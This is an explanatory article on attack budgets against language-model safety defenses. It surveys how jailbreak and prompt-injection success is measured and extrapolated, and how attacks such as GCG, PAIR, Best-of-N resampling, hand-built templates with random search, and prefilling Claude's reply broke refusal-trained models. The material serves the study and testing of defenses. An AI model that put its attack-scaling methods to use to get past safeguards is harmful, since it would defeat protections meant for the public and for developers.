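# Language model defenses that appeared robust at small attack budgets and later failed

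## What is an attack budget, and what does a low success rate show?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce text that their developers want to prevent, such as instructions for making weapons or breaking into computers. Developers therefore add defenses, and they usually attack these themselves before releasing a model or publishing a new defense, a practice called red teaming. Often the attacks work only one time in a hundred, or never. Since 2023, other researchers have broken many of these defenses, some almost completely, with attacks that ran longer, were better tailored to the defense or came from more people. An attack budget is the resources an attacker may use to break a defense, such as queries (inputs sent to the system and the replies to them), computing power, money, calendar time or hours of human work.

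In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model will read while working for someone else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whose intent the attacker overrides. A jailbreaker works against the model's designer, often to get content that could harm the public, while a prompt injector works against the user and may get the model to send the user's private data to a stranger or delete the user's files.

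The survey *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts defenses by where they act. The easiest to add are instructions in the prompt. The developer adds a warning or repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. Refusal training changes the model itself, training it to decline harmful requests. Representation-based defenses change a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word, so that harmful content becomes harder to produce. A safeguard classifier is a separate system that checks the inputs, the outputs or both and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. Developers can combine several of these defenses.

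### Reading a success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. The name suggests the share of attacks that work, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that researchers mostly compute the share of goals that an attack achieves, where a goal is one harmful request from a test list. If the attacker gets N attempts per goal, then

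ASR@N = (goals achieved at least once within N attempts) ÷ (all goals tried).

An attack that rarely works on any single attempt can still have a high ASR@100.

Readers need more than the success rate to interpret a reported result of 0%. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) presented PAIR, a method in which one language model attacks another. The attacking model writes a prompt, the target replies, a judge program decides whether the reply amounts to a jailbreak, and the attacking model revises its prompt in response. On a list of 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% with the open model Vicuna, 48% with GPT-4, 4% with Llama-2 and 0% with Claude-2.

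PAIR ran 30 conversations of up to three rounds for each request, so its zero success rate covers at most 90 queries per request and doesn't show what would have happened with 900. Unequal numbers of attempts also make comparisons between attacks misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another scored 31% against the same model. The first had 392 replies per request in which to find a success, and the second had one. They also sent a list of supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, 50 times each and with the randomness of the replies increased. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests.

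**Access and feedback.** White-box attackers have the model's weights and can observe its internal states. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and see outputs. Nasr and colleagues separate black-box attackers who can see the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs from those who see only the finished text. PAIR used finished text. Keeping a model's weights secret does not fully protect it from white-box methods. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG, which needs white-box access, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They ran it on open models and then tried the resulting attack texts on closed ones. For 86.6% of 388 requests, at least one of these texts worked on GPT-3.5, compared with 2.1% on Claude 2.

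A static attack is a fixed prompt or set of prompts. An adaptive attack responds to the particular defense, either because its designer studied how the defense works or because the attack changes with the system's replies. Chao and colleagues ran a static test of a filter that rejects improbable-looking text, using attacks they had generated against an undefended Vicuna. The filter reduced the success rate of GCG, whose output looks like gibberish, from 56% to 3%, but reduced that of PAIR, which writes ordinary sentences, only from 88% to 81%. The GCG result shows that the filter catches gibberish, but not how well it would stop an attacker who knows about the filter and searches for readable text.

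The gap can be wide even without an added defense. Nasr and colleagues tested prompt injection in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which a model handles messages, files and travel bookings. Against GPT-5 Mini with no extra protection, the benchmark's fixed template had an attack success rate of 0%. An automated search that revised its text after each failure succeeded in 75% of scenarios. It had a limit of 800 queries and used a median of 58 when it succeeded. If someone had put a useless filter in front of GPT-5 Mini and tested it only with the template, they could have wrongly credited the filter for the 0% rate.

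PAIR adapted to the target's replies, but it gave the attacking model the same instructions for every target. Chao and colleagues suggested that Claude and Llama-2 might need different instructions.

An attack's success rate depends on who or what decides which replies count as successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the replies in several ways. One attack translated requests into languages for which models have little training data, such as Zulu. It scored 96.0% under a rule that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase, but 2.7% under a language model judge that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers examined 50 of Vicuna's replies to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

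The error can also make a model look safer than it is. An attack built on fictional scenarios had a 0% success rate on all three models when a trained classifier scored the responses, and 37.3% when the language-model judge did. A developer who used only the classifier would have reported that the attack never succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels, so they could not tell which of the two was more accurate.

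Chao and colleagues did check their judges against people. Three experts labeled 100 replies, and the judge that the PAIR experiments used, Llama Guard, missed 47% of the replies that most of the experts called jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the rest. Chouldechova and colleagues give the correction for a test with one attempt per goal:

expected ASR = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)).

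With Llama Guard's error rates, a true rate of 50% would be measured as 0.53 × 0.5 + 0.07 × 0.5, or 30%. Such errors probably don't explain Claude-2's measured rate of zero. The judge flagged none of up to 9,000 replies, as expected if nearly all were plain refusals.

If an attack fails on all 100 goals in a test, its true success rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 50 goals, the number Nguyen and colleagues used, it could be as high as about 6%. The choice of goals also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activity in one much larger set and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such a list does not indicate danger, and it should not be used as the standard for judging a low rate on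 another list.

The 0% success rate shows only that PAIR found no prompt that Llama Guard judged a successful jailbreak for any of the 100 requests tested. PAIR used its standard instructions, made up to 90 queries per request, and saw only the text replies.

### What attackers spend

The PAIR paper has "twenty queries" in its title, but the average number of queries per successful attack was 10 for Vicuna, about 24 for GPT-4 and 56 for Llama-2. These averages exclude requests on which PAIR used up its query allowance and failed.

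GCG, from the same year, uses a much larger budget. It searches for a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. At each of 500 steps it evaluates 512 candidate suffixes, or 256,000 in all, nearly 3,000 times PAIR's maximum. Chao and colleagues count these evaluations as queries, but a GCG attacker runs them on a private copy of the model, where nobody can impose a rate limit or close an account.

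He, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fair ASR* that the budget for attacking a commercial service should be measured in queries to the target model. Every black-box attack needs these queries, anyone can count them, and providers limit them and watch for abuse. The count excludes work the attacker does without querying the target. ReNeLLM, which uses a helper model to rewrite requests, needed an average of only 3.9 queries to the target across five models, but it may call the helper many times before it sends the target anything. He and colleagues report those calls separately.

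Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, prefer to measure computation, counted in arithmetic operations. They borrow the idea from classical computer security, where a system's "work factor" is the effort needed to break it. Their results for one small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, show how much an equal number of steps can hide:

| Attack, ten steps per goal | Trillions of operations to reach 50% ASR | ASR after ten steps |
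|---|---|---|
| GCG | 400 | 73% |
| PAIR | 39 | 97% |
| Ready-made templates, chosen at random | 23 | 94% |

GCG, the attack that used the most compute, performed worst. The comparison is unfair to GCG, which normally runs for fifty times as many steps, but it suggests that a test that uses a lot of compute is not necessarily a demanding one.

An attack budget stated in time or money is easier to explain to someone who must approve a test. PAIR took 34 seconds and about $0.03 per success against Vicuna, while GCG with its default settings needed 1.8 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Attacks on recent models can cost far more. FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the estimates varied more than a hundredfold. For the two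 strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, its testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. This figure is not directly comparable to PAIR's $0.03, because a universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, while PAIR looks for a new prompt for each request.

Finding a technique that works repeatedly takes resources, and so does each use of it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for robustness tests, therefore measures the two separately, in queries, elapsed time and computation. GCG uses nearly all its resources to find its text, while an attack that resamples replies until one gets past the defense uses nearly all of them to carry out the attack.

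Researchers record human work less consistently than any other unit of an attack budget, and a small amount of it can greatly raise the success rate. After GCG had failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one member of Zou's team reworded them by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them.

### Three ways to strengthen an attack

Reports that a "stronger" attack broke a defense can refer to three different changes.

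An attacker can make more attempts of the same kind. Best-of-N, one of the attacks that He and colleagues compared, resends a request with small random changes and doesn't use the results of earlier tries. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it achieved 43.5% of goals within 5 queries and 96.0% within 100. TAP, a more elaborate method in which a model refines the prompts, achieved 60.5% within 5 queries and 91.5% within 100. A tester who stopped at 5 queries would have wrongly concluded that TAP was the greater threat.

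A better-designed attack can succeed more often with the same budget. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with an older method, AutoPrompt, giving each 500 steps, 512 candidates per step and 20 tokens. The main difference was that AutoPrompt chooses one position in the text before trying replacements, whereas GCG considers replacements at every position. When the goal was to make the model output an exact harmful sentence, GCG succeeded for 88% of the sentences on Vicuna and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama-2, the figures were 57% and 3%. A developer who had only AutoPrompt would have reported the 3%, and the size of the budget would not have revealed that a better attack could succeed far more often.

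The number and kind of attackers can also vary. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared the results with their automated search on 29 prompt injection scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while for every scenario, at least one participant succeeded. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The participants' combined success rate of 100% therefore seems to be due more to their number and variety than to the skill of a typical contestant.

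Most of the documented breaks changed more than one of these things at once. When the ASR against GPT-5 Mini rose from 0% to 75%, the attack had gained both a budget of hundreds of queries and the ability to rewrite itself, and the published figures don't separate the two effects. The contest comparison is similarly complicated because participants made many separate starts on each scenario, while the search made one. Nasr and colleagues think the search would have done considerably better with several.

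## How does attack success grow with the number of attempts?

The simplest way to use a larger attack budget is to repeat the same attack. Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no effect on the others. All N attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

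If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 0.1% with one attempt, 9.5% with 100, 63% with 1,000 and over 99.99% with 10,000. A developer who tried such a goal 100 times would probably see only refusals, while an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

Some goals on a test list are harder than others, so p varies between them. ASR@N is the average of this formula over all the goals, and it can't be calculated from the average p alone. Suppose two systems both have an ASR of 0.5% at one attempt. In the uniform system, every goal has p = 0.005. In the half-immune system, half of the goals have p = 0.01 and the other half have p = 0. After 10 attempts per goal, their ASRs are 4.9% and 4.8%, a difference too small for a test of ordinary size to detect. After 1,000 attempts, the uniform system is at about 99%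 and the half-immune system is at 50%, where it stays however long the attacker continues.

For a given single-attempt success rate, the worst case for the defender is that every goal is equally easy to achieve. When some goals are much easier than others, many of the successes are repeats on goals the attacker has already achieved. If attacks always succeeded on 0.5% of goals and never on the rest, the attack success rate (ASR) would stay at 0.5% however many attempts were made. A single-attempt rate of 0.5% is therefore compatible with an ASR anywhere from 0.5% to 99% at 1,000 attempts.

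Real defenses differ in this way too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, made 100 attempts at each of 100 goals against Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, behind different defenses. These included SAGE, which instructs the model to assess each request before answering it, and the safeguard classifier Llama Guard 3. With SAGE, 99.8% of attempts failed, and with Llama Guard 3, 95.6% did. The attacker achieved 12 goals at least once against SAGE and 10 against Llama Guard 3, a difference too small to rank the defenses, even though a developer comparing failure rates would choose SAGE. The successful attempts against Llama Guard 3 were all on the same ten goals. If every attempt against it had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have achieved about 99 goals.

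### Best-of-N jailbreaking and the power law

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack of the same name, which repeatedly sends a request with random changes such as odd capitalization and scrambled letters. To measure how the attack's success grows with the number of attempts, the researchers took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests, and tried up to 10,000 variants of each on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. They read every reply that an automatic judge had flagged and counted it as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the answer was incomplete.

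Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once in plain words. The attack success rate rose to 41% with 100 variants per request and 78% with 10,000. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it rose from 0% with one plain attempt per request to 50% with 10,000 variants. For GPT-4o, it reached 50% with 100 variants, at a cost of $9, and 89% with 10,000.

Resending an unchanged request also works sometimes, because models choose their words partly at random. But at 500 attempts, variants of the request achieved at least 3.5 times as many goals as plain repetition on each of three models. A variant that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time, so few variants work reliably, and most successes depend on a lucky reply as well as the prompt.

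The growth is slower than the formula for a single goal would suggest. If all 159 requests had been equally hard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 attempts would have meant over 99% at 1,000. The attack was still at 78% after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues found that the curves roughly follow

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants that they fitted for each model. This is a power law. When the ASR is high, the left side is close to the share of goals that the attacker has not yet achieved, and each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same number. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a b of about 0.28, which divides the left side by about 1.9 each time. If the line continued, 100,000 attempts would achieve about 88% of the goals.

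A power law would let a tester forecast the results of large attacks from smaller ones. Hughes and colleagues used only the first 1,000 attempts to predict the ASR at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text attacks. The forecasts were consistently too low for the most vulnerable models. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, the measured curve flattened at high N, but this was partly an artifact, because the search stopped on a request as soon as the judge flagged a success. If human reviewers later rejected that success, the request counted as a failure even though the attack had attempts left.

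The power law is surprising because the chance of continued failure on a single goal is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially, much faster than any power of N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the Best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that the failure rate for each goal did fall exponentially. The power law appears only in the average across goals. After N attempts, the goals that remain are mostly those with p below about 1/N. If the density of goals near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), then the share of goals with p below 1/N is proportional to N^(−b), and so is the share that the attacker has yet to achieve.

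Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild assumptions, a power law in the average requires a density of this form near zero. This explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues had noticed. The ASR against Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law because no goals were nearly immune to the attack, which achieved all of them within the attempts allowed.

The exponent therefore depends on the hardest goals in the list, which are also the goals that a small test measures worst. If p is well below 1 in 100, a test of 100 attempts will usually record zero successes, just as it would for p = 0.

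### The Beta model

To forecast the curve, a tester must assume something about how p varies between goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and its average is α/(α + β). When α is small, p is close to zero for many goals.

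The Beta distribution makes the average easy to calculate. Multiplying the density by the chance of N failures, (1 − p)^N, only adds N to the exponent of (1 − p), so the result has the same form with β + N in place of β. The share of goals that survive N attempts is the ratio of the two normalizing constants, and

ASR@N = 1 − B(α, β + N) ÷ B(α, β),

where B, the beta function, is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. For large N the ratio approaches a constant times N^(−α). This is the power law again, with α as its exponent, as the argument about goals near zero predicts.

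The table adds a Beta system with α = 0.2 and β = 39.8 to the two imaginary systems from before. All three have the same single-attempt attack success rate.

| Attempts per goal | Uniform: every p = 0.005 | Half-immune: p = 0.01 or 0 | Beta: α = 0.2, β = 39.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% | 48% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 50% | 67% |

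At 1,000 attempts, attacks succeed at almost the same rate against the half-immune and Beta systems. The rate has stopped rising for the half-immune system, but further attempts against the Beta system would succeed on hundreds more of every thousand goals.

Feng and colleagues estimate α from n attempts per goal and then extrapolate from the success rate they measured at n:

forecast ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

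Suppose that an attack achieves 60% of goals in 100 attempts. With α = 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%, and reaching 95% would take about 102,000. With α = 0.6, it would take only 3,200. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small α means rapid growth, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

### The dispute over forecasts

Feng and colleagues tested their Beta method on 159 HarmBench requests with twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the ASR at 1,000, then ran the 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, had an average error of 12.04 points. It treats every request with no success in 100 attempts as permanently immune. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the actual ASR@1,000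 was 92.6% under one judge, while the simpler method predicted 77.2% and the Beta method 89.4%.

The ranking of attacks also changed as the number of attempts rose, as it did for TAP and Best-of-N in the comparison by He and colleagues. On GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write attack suffixes had a higher success rate than random text changes at one attempt, but random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. The trained model reached only 75.2% at 1,000 attempts.

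Feng and colleagues point out that the fitted α and β apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and list of goals, so a new combination needs a new fit. All twelve combinations they fitted used models with no added defense. Zhang and colleagues tried the same approach on models defended by SAGE, with requests rewritten as code-completion tasks, and found that the approach failed. With 100 attempts per goal, the attack never succeeded on 33 of 100 goals for Llama-3.1-8B, 78 for Qwen2.5-7B and 85 for Gemma-2-9B. Zhang and colleagues therefore extended the Beta model with a separate group of goals at exactly p = 0. For Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted model gave an ASR@100 of 55.3%, compared with 67.0% in the data used to fit it. Its forecast for 1,000 attempts was 64.5%, still below the 67.0% the attack had already reached in 100.

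Their explanation is that a single Beta curve cannot describe a mixture of goals that succeed on nearly every attempt and goals that rarely succeed. They declined to forecast beyond 100 attempts. Their result suggests that a forecast that works on undefended models may not work on defended ones. It does not directly refute Feng and colleagues, who used a different fitting procedure and started their forecast from the measured ASR@100, so they could not have undershot it. Such forecasts can also rest on very little data. When Zhang and colleagues reran the Gemma test with a different random seed and on different hardware, the number of goals achieved fell from 15 to 8. A success rate of 0.22% means only about 22 successes in 10,000 attempts, and chance largely determines how many different goals those successes cover.

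Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) dispute the shape of the curve itself. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, they found that it can change from a power law to exponential growth. They sampled many replies to harmful requests, with and without attack text from GCG or another automated method, AutoDAN. (They call this text a prompt injection, although the user adds it.) The share of surviving goals fell roughly as N^(−ν) without the text, but could fall as N^(−ν) × e^(−μN) with it. Here ν and μ are constants, and the exponential factor dominates when N is large.

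In their account, the power law comes from requests that almost never get a harmful reply when the attacker adds no text. A strong attack text gives even the safest request some minimum chance of a harmful reply. If that minimum were 1%, at most 0.004% of requests would still have produced no harmful reply after 1,000 attempts. The departure from a power law depended on how strong the attack was relative to the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed clearly from a power law under attack, while GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to one.

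Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the curve changes from a power law to an exponential because the list of requests is short. After enough attempts, nearly all the remaining chance that the attack fails comes from the hardest request on the list, and for a single request that chance falls exponentially. The curve would therefore speed up even if the power law held perfectly for an unlimited supply of requests. Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on two small Qwen models and redrew the curves with random subsets of the requests. The exponential phase began earlier for smaller subsets.

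That is good evidence that a short list can produce the effect. But it may not fully explain what Halder and colleagues saw, because they attacked with program-optimized text, while Biroli added random noise to the requests. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run the optimized attacks on progressively longer lists and check whether the exponential phase keeps moving to higher N.

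Biroli also found no fixed exponent in the part of the curve before the change. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. In Biroli's model, the goals' chances of success follow an approximately log-normal distribution, which has fewer goals extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution does. Fitted to at most 100 variants per request, Biroli's model predicted the share of surviving goals at up to 10,000 variants to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta method was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one language model and nearly 2 on the other. When the exponent rises, a power law fitted to a small test will understate the success of a large attack, which matches the low forecasts that Hughes and colleagues got for their most vulnerable models.

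The evidence for this improvement comes from small open models, and mostly from adding noise to the numbers that represent the input inside the model, which requires white-box access. The main judge was also unreliable, since a human check found that only 14% of the replies it had flagged on one model were harmful. Biroli repeated the analysis with a stricter judge, whose flags were right 79% of the time, and the forecasts remained about as accurate. When both judges had to agree for an attempt to count as a success, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded.

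*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four kinds of attack by the computation they use and fits their success with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. The half-immune system behaves like this. The choice of curve matters most for goals that no one has yet achieved. If the curve levels off below 100%, some of those goals will never be achieved, whereas a power law implies that all of them eventually will be. A test that ends while success is still rising can't show which curve is right.

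Published forecasts of how often one simple attack will succeed against an undefended model, given ten times as many attempts, have usually been accurate to within a few percentage points. Biroli's results for a hundredfold extrapolation are encouraging but cover only two small models. Only one of these studies tried to forecast attack success against a defended model, and its forecast failed.

### What zero successes can rule out

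Tests of a strong defense often end with no success at all, which leaves no curve to fit. A tester can still put an upper limit on p. If the true chance of success is p, the probability of seeing n failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the 3% limit already mentioned for 100 failures, and 0.3% for 1,000. (Zhang and colleagues give 3.6% for zero successes in 100, because their interval leaves 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one.)

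If all n attempts in a test fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate per attempt is about 3/n. At that rate, n attempts in a row would all fail only about 5% of the time, so an attacker who makes another n attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test of 1,000 failed attempts therefore cannot rule out that an attacker would probably succeed with 1,000 more.

If a test makes one attempt at each of 100 goals, the rule gives an upper bound on the average single-attempt success rate over similar goals. If all 100 attempts target one goal, the bound applies only to p for that goal.

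The attempts must also be independent, which is easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues discovered that in one of their early experiments, the 100 attempts per goal were one attempt repeated. The attack produced the same prompt every time, and they had set the model to always choose its most likely words. Numerical noise in the software made the replies differ slightly, so nothing looked wrong when they read them one by one. They reran the experiment with randomness turned on, and now recommend reporting how many of the replies to each request are distinct.

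A classifier can cause the same problem even when the model's own replies vary. Llama Guard 3 almost always gave the same verdict on the same prompt. In 100 repetitions of one code-completion prompt per goal, it blocked every attempt for 86 goals and let every attempt through for 10. So for most goals, the 100 attempts were effectively one test of the classifier. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the request before each attempt, the attacker achieved 57 goals on Llama-3.1-8B instead of 13.

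The rule of three fails against an attacker who uses each failure to improve the next attempt. Let p₁ be the chance of success on the first attempt, p₂ the chance on the second after one failure, and so on. The probability of n failures is then (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If all n attempts fail, the same 95% argument shows that p₁ to pₙ add up to no more than about 3. Their average is therefore at most about 3/n, but the chance of success on the next attempt could be much higher. An attacker could learn how the defense works from 100 failures and have a 50% chance of success on attempt 101.

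The Beta model has the same limitation, since it assumes that p stays constant for each goal. Biroli excludes attacks such as GCG and PAIR from the log-normal model for a similar reason, because they revise their text step by step. Learning which jailbreaks work can help even an attacker that has only weak ones. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) gave automated attackers only the ten least effective jailbreaks from a larger collection. The attackers that learned which ones worked reached an ASR of about 50% across 15 models, compared with about 20% for one that chose at random.

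An attacker who learns may also switch methods. Zhang and colleagues first ran Best-of-N's random text changes against SAGE, with 100 attempts at each of 100 goals. All 10,000 attempts failed on each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. By the rule of three, the average chance of success on those goals was below about 0.03% per attempt. That limit is sound for the random text changes, but with the same number of attempts, the code-completion prompts achieved 22 goals on Qwen2.5-7B and 15 on Gemma-2-9B.

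## What broke models that had been trained to refuse?

In 2024, researchers broke Meta's Llama-2-Chat and Anthropic's Claude 2, the models with the best reputation for refusing, by changing the method of attack. Zhang and colleagues later did the same with SAGE.

That reputation rested on tests such as *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which contains a list of harmful requests and a comparison of 18 attacks on 33 models. The table gives the share of attack texts that worked on the list's 200 self-contained requests, which exclude requests for copyrighted text and requests that come with background material. The human jailbreaks are prompts that people had already used on chatbots.

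| Model | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Human jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 34.5% | 7.5% | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 36.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 2 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 1.1% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | 90.5% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 83.4% |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 57.5% | 76.5% | 5.2% |

The attack budgets were modest, with each GCG text taking about 20 minutes to produce on a high-end graphics processor. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the commercial models that some attacks relied on with an open one, Mixtral, and acknowledged that this could weaken the attacks. They set the target models to always generate their most likely words, so no attack could succeed through a lucky random reply. The GCG figures for Claude come from texts made on open models, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret. The Claude figures also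 reflect filters in Anthropic's interface that testers could not switch off, as well as refusal training.

R2D2 was the researchers' own attempt at a stronger defense. They took Mistral 7B, the base model from which other developers had made the helpful but barely safety-trained Zephyr, and trained it against GCG while GCG was attacking it. They kept a pool of 180 attack texts. In each of 500 rounds they drew eight, let GCG improve each for five steps against the current model, and then adjusted the model to reduce

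−log(1 − p(harmful opening | attack text)) − log p(refusal | attack text).

The first term penalized the model for giving any probability to the opening that GCG tried to produce, and the second rewarded a fixed refusal. A third term, computed on ordinary conversations, kept the model useful. The training run contained 20,000 GCG steps in total, equal to 40 ordinary attacks of 500 steps each.

GCG's success rate fell to 5.9% over the whole list, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, and to zero on the self-contained requests. TAP still succeeded on 76.5% of the self-contained requests, only 6.5 points less than on Zephyr. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the protection was weaker against attacks unlike GCG and suggested training against several attacks.

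### Attacks made for one model

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2025, first released in 2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion reported 100% attack success on R2D2, GPT-4o, three sizes of Llama-2-Chat and every Claude model they tested from 2.0 to 3.5 Sonnet. They used 50 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the reply 10 on a scale of 1 to 10.

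Their attack on Llama-2-Chat used the same prompt template, written by hand, for every request, and an automated search for a short text to add to it. The search made random changes to this text and kept those that raised the probability of an agreeable first word, without needing the model's weights. It ran for up to 10,000 iterations and 10 restarts. On the 7B model, the template alone never worked, while the template with the search succeeded on 50% of the requests. When the researchers started each search from a text that had already worked on an easier request, the attack succeeded on all of the requests.

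Each iteration of the attack tests one candidate, so a run makes at most 10,000 evaluations, compared with 256,000 for GCG. One run per request was enough for the 7B model, on which GCG had achieved a 54% success rate. The gain came from a better starting point and human work on the template, not from more computation. The paper does not report how many hours that work took. The 7B model was already less robust than PAIR's results suggested, since an earlier attack that phrased requests persuasively had reached 92% with ten restarts and 46% with one.

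Against R2D2, the standard template achieved 8% of the goals, and adding the search raised this only to 12%. A prompt with a different layout, built around a worked example, achieved 90% without the search and 100% with it.

Anthropic did not reveal the probabilities that guide the search for Claude. But its API let customers write the start of Claude's reply, and doing this with the template was enough to break the models. Claude 2.0 took up to 10 restarts per request and Claude 2.1 up to 100. GPT-4 wrongly counted about 20% of Claude 2.1's replies as successful attacks, so the true rate was probably nearer 80%. An attacker limited to an ordinary chat window could not have written the start of the reply. Alternatively, attack texts developed on GPT-4 succeeded on every request with Claude 2.0 but on none with Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus.

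The jump to 100% is somewhat smaller than it looks. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare their result on R2D2 with an earlier best of 61%, but that figure includes requests for copyrighted text, on which nearly every attack fails. On self-contained requests, which are more like theirs, TAP had already reached 76.5%. Success on all 50 requests is also compatible with a true success rate of about 94%. A reply that GPT-4 scores 10 may still be of little use to a criminal, as the researchers note. Three other judges gave nearly the same results in almost all cases, so the choice of judge does not explain the attack's success.

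### Why training against GCG did not stop other attacks

Refusal training uses a sample of inputs, and developers hope the refusals will carry over to other inputs. GCG's attack texts all have the same layout, a plain request followed by a machine-generated string. A model trained on these texts can do well by learning to refuse anything with that layout, without getting better at recognizing harmful requests in other forms.

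The results on R2D2 fit this explanation. A new search algorithm that kept the old layout achieved 12% of the goals, while a new layout with no search achieved 90%. The new layout worked less well on Llama-2-Chat, so it exploited a weakness in R2D2 that Llama-2-Chat largely lacked and wasn't simply a stronger prompt. GPT-4o had its own weakness. The standard template never worked on it, but a version rewritten for GPT-4o achieved 72% of the goals without any search.

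Mazeika and colleagues thought that a ready-made set of attacks could measure a trained model's robustness fairly well, and that custom attacks were needed mainly for external defenses such as filters. Andriushchenko and colleagues replied that even a large set of fixed attacks can greatly overestimate robustness. The ready-made set exposed R2D2 because it happened to include PAIR and TAP, but it failed to expose Claude 2, on which none of its attacks succeeded more than 5% of the time.

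### Two early input defenses

While developers were training models to refuse, other researchers tried to stop attack texts before they reached the model. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a prompt of n tokens, the filter computes

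−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

and blocks the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest value for any plain harmful request in their test set, so that the filter would react only to what an attacker had added. A second version applied the same rule to each stretch of ten tokens.

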